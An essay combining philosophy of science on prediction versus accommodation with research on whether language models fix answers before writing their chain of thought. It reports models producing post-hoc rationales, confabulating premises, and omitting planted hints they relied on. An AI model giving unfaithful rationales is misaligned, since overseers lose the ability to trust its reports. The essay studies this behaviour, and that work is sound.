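# Do justifications built backward from a known conclusion deserve less trust than forward reasoning?

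## What counts as a justification built backward

People often settle on an answer first and work out the reasons later. A manager interviews six applicants, likes one within a few minutes, and makes the offer that evening. The company requires a written justification for every hire, so the next morning the manager writes a page about the applicant's experience, references and calm under questioning. Everything on the page may be true, but a director who knows how it was written will probably trust it less than notes the manager had worked through before choosing. It is not obvious that the director is right to trust it less.

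Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century over the closely related question of whether evidence supports a theory less when a scientist built the theory to fit that evidence. The problem now also matters in practice, because language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, produce reasons as readily as answers, and people use those reasons to decide whether to rely on the answers.

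A *rationale* is a stated set of reasons for an answer. In *forward reasoning*, the steps come before the answer and determine it. A *backward rationale*, such as the manager's page, is written after the answer is fixed, in order to lead to that answer. A *chain of thought* is the passage of reasoning that many language models write before their final answer. An *overseer* is whoever must decide whether to rely on an AI system's answer or action, which may be a person in the director's position or another automated system.

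### Four ways of starting from the answer

The most familiar case is a model that gives an answer and is then asked to explain it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that the explanation is introspection. On their account, a model generates the explanation by the same process that generated the answer, with no separate information about how that process went. Such an explanation is backward by definition because it comes after the answer, but it can still be right, since the answer may have come from good reasoning that the explanation happens to repeat.

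Someone can also give a model the answer at the start. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the practice of giving a model a question Q and an answer A and having it write reasoning R that leads from one to the other. The reasoning then comes from the distribution P(R | Q, A), whereas a model working unaided draws it from P(R | Q). Developers supply the answer because they have many verified answers but few worked derivations. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), a prompt includes the correct answer and the instruction "Please produce plausible reasoning for this answer". A hint can have a similar effect. When Anthropic's model Claude was given a hard calculation and a hint about the result, it sometimes worked backward, finding intermediate steps that would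 lead to the hinted number (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic, 2025).

In another case, the model settles on an answer internally before it writes any reasoning, even though nobody supplied the answer and the reasoning appears before the conclusion on the page. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, call this post-hoc reasoning and the answer a *pre-committed answer*. They could often predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written a word of reasoning. An overseer who has only the text would have trouble detecting this, because the text is laid out like forward reasoning.

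Searching for a proof of something you already believe also counts. Adding up the odd numbers in order gives running totals of 1, 4, 9 and 16, all perfect squares. Most people who notice this are convinced of the pattern long before they can prove it. They then look for an argument that supports it, and find that going from n² to (n + 1)² adds 2n + 1, which is the next odd number. This argument is a backward rationale by the definition above, whether a person or a machine finds it, and it is also a valid proof. If the pattern were false, there would be no valid proof to find, however convinced the searcher was. So "backward" describes an order of events, and whether that order does any harm has to be argued separately.

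### Supporting an answer and reporting its cause

An overseer may want to know whether a rationale supports the answer, meaning that its reasons make the answer more likely to be right, or whether it reports what produced the answer. Discussions of AI explanations often treat these as one question, but a simple arithmetic problem is enough to show that they are different.

Anthropic traced the computation inside Claude as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When researchers asked the model how it had got there, it described the schoolbook method, in which 6 and 9 make 15, you write the 5 and carry the 1, and 3, 5 and 1 make 9. This is a sound argument for 95 but a false account of what happened inside the model. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 might answer 85 and explain that 6 and 9 make 15, so the last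 digit is 5, and that 3 and 5 make 8. That explanation accurately describes how the pupil got 85 but gives no good reason to believe that answer.

Researchers call the reporting property *faithfulness*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Plausibility also differs from support. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong. Finding an explanation persuasive is therefore weak evidence that it is faithful or that it supports the answer.

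Cox and colleagues sort reasoning by whether all the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. They call it confabulation when the conclusion follows but at least one premise is false, and non-entailment when the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. The pupil's explanation is a non-entailment, since 6 and 9 do make 15 and 3 and 5 do make 8, but the conclusion doesn't follow from those sums. If the manager invented the applicant's calm under questioning, that part of the page is confabulation. The scheme suits questions with a definite answer better than it suits hiring, where good reasons only make a choice more or less likely to be right.

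How much faithfulness matters depends on what the overseer wants the rationale for. Herrewijnen and colleagues make two recommendations that seem to conflict. They advise treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reached its conclusion, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The second claim seems too strong. Someone who wants to know whether 36 and 59 make 95 can safely use the carrying argument, because anyone can check each step, although it would mislead someone who wants to know what method Claude will apply to the next sum.

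### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science speak of *accommodation* when a theory fits evidence its author built it to fit, and of *prediction* when it fits evidence that played no part in building it. They call evidence of the second kind use-novel. In this sense, a theory can predict a fact that was already known. Astronomers knew about the peculiar motion of Mercury's orbit well before Einstein, but general relativity still predicted it if Einstein made no use of it in constructing the theory. Historians disagree about whether he did. Older writers required the evidence to be unknown when the theory was constructed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains that this requirement lost favour because it made the strength of evidence depend, implausibly, on when people happened to learn a fact. *Predictivism* is the view that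 predicted evidence supports a theory more than accommodated evidence does.

William Whewell, a Victorian historian and philosopher of science, held that correctly predicting unknown facts counts for more than any explanation of known ones. The philosopher John Stuart Mill disagreed, and their quarrel is the classic one on the question. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, Whewell wrote that a prediction coming true is "nothing strange, if the theory be true", but quite unaccountable otherwise. In 1846 astronomers used Newton's theory to work out the existence, position and mass of an unseen planet, Neptune. Whewell thought this would have been close to miraculous if the theory were wrong.

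He also compared a theory to the key of a cipher, a comparison that Coko (2023) follows through the dispute in *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century*. A key that makes sense of the visible letters has passed a modest test. If the reader then uses it to work out what a covered part of the inscription says, and the uncovered text matches, that is a sign that the key is correct.

Mill thought such successes "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and of no special interest to scientists. He used the cipher example against Whewell, arguing that a mistaken reading that fitted all the visible letters could be expected to fit the few hidden ones too, for instance if the writer had deliberately given the inscription two meanings. When a hypothesis fits a fact, whether or not the fact was already known, another hypothesis may fit it just as well. Later physics supports Mill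 on this point. Coko observes that the theories Whewell admired most, Newtonian gravitation and the wave theory of light, are not strictly true by present standards, despite their success.

But prediction can count for more, as Whewell holds, without guaranteeing truth. Suppose one reader applies a single rule to the whole inscription, while another gives each awkward letter a new meaning as it comes up. As Mill says, the first reader may well keep succeeding on the covered letters whether or not the rule is right, but the second will soon fail there. An onlooker may be unable to tell the two readers apart from the visible letters alone, and in that case the covered letters help to distinguish them.

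John Maynard Keynes, who wrote on probability as well as economics, called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people believe in it because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually already has some reason for it, and that reason, together with the data, makes the hypothesis stronger. In his view, a pure guess gains nothing from being made before the evidence comes in.

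Karl Popper objected to theories that could accommodate anything. Popper (1962), in *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories*, recalls describing a case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper then imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. In Adler's theory, the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Freud's theory could explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation. Popper came to think this constant fit was a weakness, though admirers of the theories took it for a strength. He contrasted it with Einstein's claim that starlight bends as it passes the sun, which the photographs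 from the 1919 eclipse could have refuted.

Popper was a predictivist only in a loose sense. He wanted to know what makes a theory scientific, and he denied that any evidence, predicted or not, could make a theory probable. His complaint still applies to rationales. If the manager could have written an equally good page for any of the six applicants, the page gives the director little reason to think that the chosen applicant was the best.

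Later predictivists disagree about why prediction matters. *Strong predictivism* holds that prediction is better in itself. *Weak predictivism* holds that it is a sign of something else that matters, such as the independent grounds Keynes had in mind. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, illustrate the disagreement with three scientists. One predicts a result and then obtains it. Another collects evidence and alters her theory to fit. A third does the same in secret, then publicly "predicts" the evidence she already has. Someone who thinks prediction is worth no more than accommodation must say that the third scientist lied about something incidental. A strong predictivist will say that she claimed support her theory lacks. A weak predictivist will say that she faked a useful sign, though a colleague who could inspect the theory's merits directly would not need it.

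If the strong form applied to rationales, a backward one would deserve somewhat less trust even after an overseer had checked everything in it. On the weak form, the reduction in trust reflects checks the overseer hasn't yet made, and it shrinks as the overseer makes them. Douglas and Magnus think prediction is a sign of several different merits, depending on the kind of inference, which would mean that no single check can replace prediction.

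Either form can allow that accommodated evidence gives some support, and most predictivists now grant this. Douglas and Magnus repeat an example from the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober. Marsha lays a tape measure along her desk, reads 150, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Although she built the hypothesis to fit the reading, there is nothing wrong with it.

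### How far the analogy reaches

The writer of a backward rationale adjusts the premises until they yield the answer, much as a scientist might adjust a theory until it yields the data. Both have arranged the fit, so the reader wonders how much it should count as evidence.

The comparison fails because the two cases hold different kinds of things fixed. Marsha's reading is an observation, and the doubt is about the width of the desk. In a backward rationale, the thing held fixed is often the claim in doubt. Nobody has observed that the applicant is the best of the six, which is what the page was supposed to show.

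Popper suspected that it is circular to offer a theory to explain a fact and then cite that fact as the only reason to believe the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts the philosopher Bamford's reply that this is not circular, because the fact is evidence for the theory, while the theory *explains* the fact and is not evidence for it. The reply works because we have reason to accept the fact independently of the theory. In a rationale, however, the premises are meant to be evidence for the answer. If the only reason to accept them is that they lead to the answer, the rationale is circular and Bamford's reply does not apply.

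Invented numbers can show the size of the mistake. Suppose the director thinks it 60% likely that the applicant is the best of the six, having already counted the manager's liking for the applicant as evidence. The page contains a premise that, if true, would guarantee that the applicant is the best, and the director thinks the premise 30% likely. Learning that the applicant is the best would raise the premise's probability to 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%, but the director has not learned this. If the director raises it to 50% anyway because the premise explains the choice so well, and then uses the premise to judge the applicant, the director's confidence that the applicant is the best rises to about 71%. The correct figures are still 30% for the premise and 60% for the applicant, because the director has no new facts about the applicant.

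The analogy holds better when someone has already verified the answer. A developer who gives a model a checked solution and asks for a derivation is in roughly the scientist's position, with a secure result and a doubtful explanation of it. If the derivation reaches the right result, that is some evidence in its favour, though the developer no longer needs the derivation to establish the answer.

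It also holds for the question of what produced an answer. Claude's answer of 95 is an observed fact, as firm as Marsha's reading, and "it carried the 1" is an ordinary hypothesis about the cause. Mill's worry applies directly here, because carrying the 1 and running two paths in parallel both yield 95. We can't tell from the output which method Claude used, just as we can't tell from the visible letters which of two readings of an ambiguous inscription is right. Anthropic could find out only by looking inside the model, at evidence that wasn't used in the explanation.

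## How to tell whether a model fixed its answer before reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from the question and everything it has written so far. If it writes a chain of thought first, it can use all of that reasoning when it writes the answer. But it has also processed the question before writing its first token, and for an easy question that may be enough to settle the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) warned in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that although the reasoning comes before the answer, "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one".

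Whether the reasoning determined an answer depends on what the model would have answered if the reasoning had been different or absent. Researchers remove or alter the reasoning, plant a hint and see whether the answer changes, or try to read the answer from the model's internal activity before the reasoning starts. These methods measure slightly different things, and their results differ on some tasks.

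### Removing or corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues cut a chain of thought after each sentence and had the model answer from the part that remained. If a model gives the same answer after two of ten sentences as it does after all ten, the last eight apparently didn't change it. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a summary of these early experiments, reports that the models' reliance on their reasoning varied with the task, and that larger models ignored their reasoning more often than smaller ones. One likely explanation is that larger models can answer more questions without writing out the steps.

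Cox and colleagues tried both removing and corrupting the reasoning. They tested five models, small by present standards at between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a statement followed from a few premises about the order of some objects, whether a social action was acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, no more than 20% of the answers changed.

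They then replaced the reasoning with a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer without stating it. On the anachronism questions, this changed more than half of each model's answers, whereas removing the reasoning had changed at most 14%. So an answer can be settled early, in the sense that the model can produce it without further reasoning, and still change when the model is given different reasoning. Removing the reasoning tests only for the first of these.

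Removing a model's reasoning can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to losing that reasoning. Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five models, changed 52% of its correct answers about sport when the researchers replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis. Yet it got 77.8% of the sports questions right when they asked for an answer alone, so the odd format probably accounts for some of the changes.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* proposes a finer measure called necessity. Let p₁ be the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning, and p₀ the probability of the same answer when an instruction tells the model not to reason. Then

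necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) / −(log p₁ + log p₀).

The score is zero when the reasoning makes no difference and approaches 1 as p₀ approaches zero. The researchers checked it on a model they had trained to write reasoning with the answer already in the prompt.

The score is easy to misread when the model is nearly certain. If removing the reasoning lowers the probability of an answer from 99% to 90%, necessity is about 0.83, even though the model will almost always give the same answer. A fall from 90% to 10% gives only a slightly higher score, about 0.91. The measure is safer for tracking how a model changes during training, as its inventors used it, than for judging from a single score how much an answer depended on the reasoning.

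More recent truncation experiments locate the point at which an answer settles. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. They left out questions the models could answer correctly without reasoning. In most of the remaining cases, confidence in the final answer rose abruptly at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest jump in confidence on competition mathematics was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through that model's reasoning, but only 13% to 23% of the way through a Gemma 4 model's.

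Before the boundary, the models often switched answers, even after reaching some confidence in one. After it, the answer hardly changed, even though the text still included doubts and rechecks of the work. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps have "little to no influence" on the answer.

Their corruption test supports a weaker conclusion. They altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard mathematics problems and measured how often the final answer stayed the same. With 20% of the numbers altered, it stayed the same in 61% of runs when the errors came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after. With 50% altered, the figures were 27% and 72%, so more than a quarter of the answers still changed when the errors came after the boundary.

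The comparison is also uneven because, in the runs with early errors, the researchers cut off everything after the boundary, so the model had no chance to notice and repair a mistake. When an answer stays the same after a recheck, the model may still have been checking its work, just as a bookkeeper who adds up a correct column twice gets the same total both times. A better test would put an error in the early steps, let the model continue, and see whether it catches the error.

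### Planting a hint

Another approach is to change the question rather than the reasoning. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes two earlier examples. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a biasing feature in a prompt could change a model's answer without the model mentioning it in its explanation. Anthropic later tested reasoning models with planted hints. According to Jo, when the models had demonstrably used a hint, they mentioned it only 25% to 39% of the time.

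In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) classified models' responses to hints by comparing them with the answers the models gave without hints. They asked three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions first without a hint and then with a hint towards each option in turn. Suppose a model chooses A without a hint. After a hint towards B, they call its response *motivated* if it switches to B and *resistant* if it stays with A. If the hint is towards A and the model chooses A, they call the response *aligned*, because the model would have given that answer anyway.

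One kind of hint was an expert's opinion, and another was a tag in the prompt that marked an option as correct. The third kind put an answer into the conversation as though the model had already given it, followed by a request to explain its reasoning. This third kind produced the most motivated responses, and the tag produced the fewest. The third kind is also the closest to the ordinary practice of asking for an answer and then an explanation, though part of its effect may come from a tendency to stay consistent with an earlier reply.

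Resistant responses were most common on algebra problems, while motivated responses were much more common on common-sense questions. This may be because working through an algebra problem usually exposes a wrong hint, whereas someone can make a decent case for several answers to a common-sense question.

A motivated response shows that the hint changed the answer, but not when. The model might have reached the end of an honest attempt, found two options close, and used the expert's opinion to choose between them. Following a hint isn't always a mistake, because an expert's opinion is evidence, but a rationale that leaves the hint out misleads the reader. An aligned response doesn't prove that the reasoning ran forward. A model could adopt the hinted answer immediately and write a justification for it, even if it would have reached the same answer without the hint.

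In the earlier example of Claude working backward from a hint, Anthropic's researchers gave it a problem that required finding the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly, and then multiplying it by 5. They also told it that a person had got 4 by hand. The researchers found that the model internally combined the hinted 4 with the upcoming multiplication by 5 to get 0.8, which it then wrote down as the cosine. Suppressing the internal features involved made 0.8 less likely, and when the researchers changed the hint, the model's reasoning ended at the new number.

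The same model behaved differently when it needed the square root of 0.64. It worked from the square root of 64, which is 8, and reached the right result whatever number the researchers suggested. The contrast fits Mirtaheri and Belkin's difference between algebra and common sense, because the hint determined the answer when the model couldn't work it out itself. But these are only a couple of prompts, and the researchers chose them with a good idea of what they would find.

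Models can also rationalise without any hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a coherent argument each time. They suspect an underlying bias towards "yes" or "no". They found this behaviour at rates of up to 13% among the models of that time, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

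These rates don't measure how often models settle on an answer before reasoning, because the method detects a backward rationale only when it leads to contradictory answers. A model that recalls the right answer at once and then composes reasons for it will answer both questions consistently, so the method will miss it.

### Reading the answer from internal activity

The third approach is to look for the answer inside the model before it has written any reasoning. At each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which later layers use. Researchers train a simple predictor, called a *probe*, to read some fact from those numbers.

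Cox and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". For each model and task, they used 500 training examples to calculate the average activations when the model went on to answer yes, μ(yes), and no, μ(no). They subtracted these averages to get a direction, w = μ(yes) − μ(no), and scored 500 new examples by how closely their activations pointed along w.

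The probe's success is reported as an *AUC*, or area under the curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model will answer yes than to a randomly chosen question that it will answer no. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one.

For each task, the table shows the rounded range across the five models next to the results of removing and corrupting the reasoning. The first column of figures shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models reasoned before answering.

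| Task | Gain from reasoning | Probe AUC | Answers changed by removal | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 2 to 14% | 52 to 78% |
| Social acceptability | −0.2 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0 to 2% | 10 to 38% |
| Sports | 9.4 | 0.81 to 0.96 | 10 to 52% | 16 to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0 to 20% | 18 to 40% |

The probe was almost perfect on anachronisms and social questions and did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out their answers to the deduction questions during the chain of thought.

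That is a reasonable reading of the differences between tasks, but it doesn't fit the differences between models on the logic questions. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy there from 65.4% to 89.6%, the largest gain of any model, yet the probe predicted that model's answers best. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from reasoning, and its probe had the lowest AUC, 0.69. A weak model may answer hard questions erratically, which would make its answers difficult to predict from anything. So a low AUC is not enough to show that the reasoning determined the answers.

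A probe can achieve a high AUC by picking up information that the model never uses. Cox and colleagues therefore tried *steering*, adding a multiple of w to the model's activations at every token of its response to push it towards yes or no. For comparison, they added a vector of the same length in a random direction at right angles to w. If only the size of the disturbance mattered, both should have flipped answers equally often. Pushing along w flipped more answers in every case, and its advantage was greatest in the larger models. Flips from the random push levelled off at around half the answers, which is what guessing between two options would produce.

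When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning often showed confabulation or non-entailment, the two faults described earlier. In one case of confabulation, a model steered towards yes wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In one case of non-entailment, a model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were.

Many steered responses had both faults. Cox and colleagues had another language model sort the responses, and in a random sample of 200 it put 108 in this mixed category, 47 under confabulation and 40 under non-entailment. It labelled the other 5 as sound, which must be an error because every answer in the sample was wrong.

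The model may have invented the basketball player to support an answer it already had. But the push may instead have changed which premises the model treated as plausible, and the premise it wrote then led to the answer. In that case the answer still depended on the written reasoning, although the push had corrupted the starting point. Cox and colleagues reply with the non-entailment cases, where the answer changed although the premises stayed true. However, the researchers acknowledge that the push continued while the model was writing its final answer, so it may have acted directly on those last words. Stopping the push just before the answer would help to separate the explanations. The experiment shows that a direction present before the reasoning can influence the answer, but not that an unsteered model normally goes from answer to reasons.

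The effect was much weaker in gpt-oss-20b, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried. Its probe AUC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, where it still exceeded 0.9. Even on anachronisms, steering along w flipped barely more answers than the random push. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write because their training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers.

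Even reasoning models can settle on a decision before they reason. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call a tool, an outside program such as a search engine. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the reversal.

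Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict whether a model would follow a hint. Probes applied before any reasoning distinguished motivated responses from all others with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. At telling motivated responses from aligned ones, these early probes did about as well as a small language model that had read the whole chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better than that model.

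Mirtaheri and Belkin also found that a probe could often identify which option the hint had favoured, even when the model had not followed the hint. A hint can therefore be present in the activations without deciding the answer. In one model, the probe's performance was almost perfect at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance in the middle, and rose again near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

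A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may detect only the next word, so where researchers place it affects what they can conclude. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) noticed that a model weighing several candidates has to prepare to write each name. They trained two probes on the token just before a model first named a wrong candidate in a synthetic puzzle. One identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time, against 23% by chance. The other identified the model's eventual answer only 22% of the time, against 19% by chance. A probe for the answer was right 86% of the time one token before the model finally wrote it, but no better than chance sixteen tokens earlier.

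When they tested another model on general-knowledge questions, the pattern reversed, and the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. They can't say why, because they changed the model, task and type of probe together. The problem is less serious for Cox and colleagues, whose probe reads the model before the first word of reasoning, usually several sentences before the answer.

A readout can also detect a model's commitment to an answer too late. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a mathematics problem in which the readout detected commitment only when the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", after the step that contained the inference. The readout may have tracked the wording of the answer rather than knowledge of the solution.

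*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar late rise in models that can act or abstain. Through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68, little better than the 0.63 available from text alone, but by the end it reached 0.98. This suggests that the decision formed late, which counts against the idea that models always choose before reasoning. However, activations at the end may also contain information copied from the reasoning, and given Han and colleagues' result, some of the rise may reflect the words the model was about to write.

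### What an early answer leaves open

Results from the largest models in these experiments suggest that question difficulty explains much of the disagreement. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in the reasoning, they used a probe to predict the final answer, forced the model to answer at once, and had another language model judge whether the text so far had reached a conclusion. On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the second model could detect a conclusion in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

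The researchers measured the mismatch as the difference in how the probe's and the reader's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so much of the mismatch remained even on hard questions. A simple probe failed on these long chains of thought, and the researchers needed one that combined information from many tokens. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the model had not yet fixed its answer.

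A question's difficulty also depends on the model. Answers to the same recall questions were generally readable earlier in larger DeepSeek models than in smaller ones. If that continues, more capable models will write after-the-fact reasoning for a growing range of questions, because more questions will be easy for them.

Even a confident early answer can change. DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, and the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that would have been right in Python 2. When the model noted the difference between the versions in its reasoning, both the text and the probe moved to another answer. Boppana and colleagues found that such changes appeared about twice as often per step in responses that weren't highly confident throughout. That supports their view that the changes usually reflect real uncertainty. But their abstract says the changes occur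 "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief, which seems too strong for a twofold difference. The written and internal changes also didn't follow each other in any consistent order.

Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away should walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Jo then used a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read which answer the first model was leaning towards shortly before it gave one. In five of the six responses that ended with the correct answer, the reading still showed a leaning towards walking. Nine of the ten correct answers in the whole experiment came when the model reasoned at length, so the reasoning may occasionally have changed a wrong answer to the right one. The sample is tiny,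 and the reading method depends heavily on wording. It succeeded in 11 of 16 test cases with one wording of the question and in 2 of 16 with another.

More generally, even when a model's early answer usually predicts its final one, the reasoning in between may be working as it should. Suppose the manager from the hiring example has a favourite within minutes in each of 100 hiring rounds, but always phones the referees and drops the favourite if they report something serious. They do so in 5 rounds. Anyone who knew the early favourites could predict 95 of the 100 hires, about as well as a good probe. Yet the calls controlled the outcome in every round, because the manager would have dropped any favourite who got a bad report.

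The difference between this manager and one who writes reasons for show is how each responds to a bad reference. Cox and colleagues ran roughly that sort of test when they inserted misleading reasoning, and on anachronisms the answers changed more often than not. But the researchers supplied the contrary reasons, and a model that would respond to an objection may seldom come up with one itself.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) reports signs of this bias in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used the probabilities each model gave when answering directly to estimate how strongly it favoured an answer before reasoning. In their main case, Mistral-7B on common-sense questions, the model tended to reason more briefly when its initial belief was stronger, explaining the favoured answer more and giving fewer reasons for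 rejecting the others. It was also more likely to keep its original answer, including when that answer was wrong. Reasoning helped more on algebra, where formal rules leave less room for prior belief. The evidence is correlational, and some of the pattern may be harmless, since an easy question needs less discussion.

None of these experiments tests whether the leading commercial models of late 2026 commit to an answer early. Probes and steering require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers generally have only for open models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report them differently, while Google DeepMind has addressed the subject in separate research but not systematically in its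 safety reports. Outsiders can still plant hints, ask reversed questions, or test whether explanations help predict behaviour, but for the most capable models only the developers can check whether an answer was present before the reasoning began.

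## What reaching the answer independently shows about the reasoner

An overseer who can't tell when a model settled on an answer may still know whether anyone gave it the answer. If nobody did, a correct answer is evidence about the reasoner (the person or system that produced it), even if the reasoner gave no reasons.

### Ninety-nine coin tosses

*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) gives the standard example. One person, the reciter, watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin and records the results, which look random. When an experimenter asks for the first 100 results, the reciter reads back the 99 and adds that the 100th will be heads. Another person, the predictor, writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the first one. The first 99 predictions turn out to be correct, and the 100th is heads, the same as the reciter's.

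The reciter and the predictor have made the same claim, and the same 99 results agree with it. Yet the people Maher consulted gave the reciter's forecast of heads about an even chance of being right and thought the predictor's was almost certain to be right. The reciter is probably guessing about the last toss, but the predictor could hardly have guessed 99 tosses correctly and so probably has some way of knowing the results in advance.

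To state this exactly, let H be the claim about all 100 tosses and E the results of the first 99. Let M stand for the fact that the person's method produced H, and O for the fact that the person had E to work from. Maher's thesis is that

P(H | M, E, not O) > P(H | M, E, O).

His proof goes through the reliability of the method. Let R mean that the method is reliable. To keep the mathematics simple, Maher assumes that a reliable method is never wrong and that any other method does no better than chance. He shows that successful prediction raises the probability of R more than accommodation does, and that a higher probability for R means a higher probability for H. Howson (2007), in *Reply to Hudson*, gives a shorter version. Once the 99 results are in, the chance of heads on the last toss is

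P(heads) = P(R) + ½ × P(not R),

so everything depends on what the 99 matches have done to P(R).

Maher puts no figure on how likely it is, before any tosses, that someone can predict a coin. Say it is one in a million. Someone without a reliable method would match 99 tosses with probability 2⁻⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

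P(R | 99 matches) = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.999999 × 2⁻⁹⁹).

The odds that the predictor has a reliable method are now about 6 × 10²³ to 1. Twenty correct predictions would have made them roughly even. The reciter would have matched the 99 results with or without a reliable method, so for the reciter P(R) stays at one in a million, and the chance of heads is 50.00005%.

The result depends on some conditions, which Maher lists. One is that we don't already know how good the method is. Dellsén (2025) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that if we knew the predictor had drawn the list at random, we would learn nothing about the method from the success. The 99 matches would be a fluke, and the odds on the last toss would still be even.

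Another condition is that the experimenter's choice of whom to inform carries no information of its own. Maher imagines an experimenter who has already tossed the coin 100 times and shows people the first 99 results only if the 100th was heads. If it was tails, the experimenter asks for an unaided prediction. A reciter who forecasts heads for the 100th toss is then right, while a predictor who forecasts heads is wrong despite the 99 successes.

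Maher thought that scientists reason as his coin-tossing audience did. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev published a periodic table of 62 elements and described three more that nobody had found. Chemists had little faith in such patterns. When John Newlands presented an earlier one in 1866, someone asked whether he had considered listing the elements alphabetically. But after chemists discovered two of Mendeleev's missing elements, gallium and scandium, they became much more confident about the third. Maher argues that going from 62 elements to 64 adds too little evidence to explain this, so they must have been impressed that Mendeleev had predicted the new ones.

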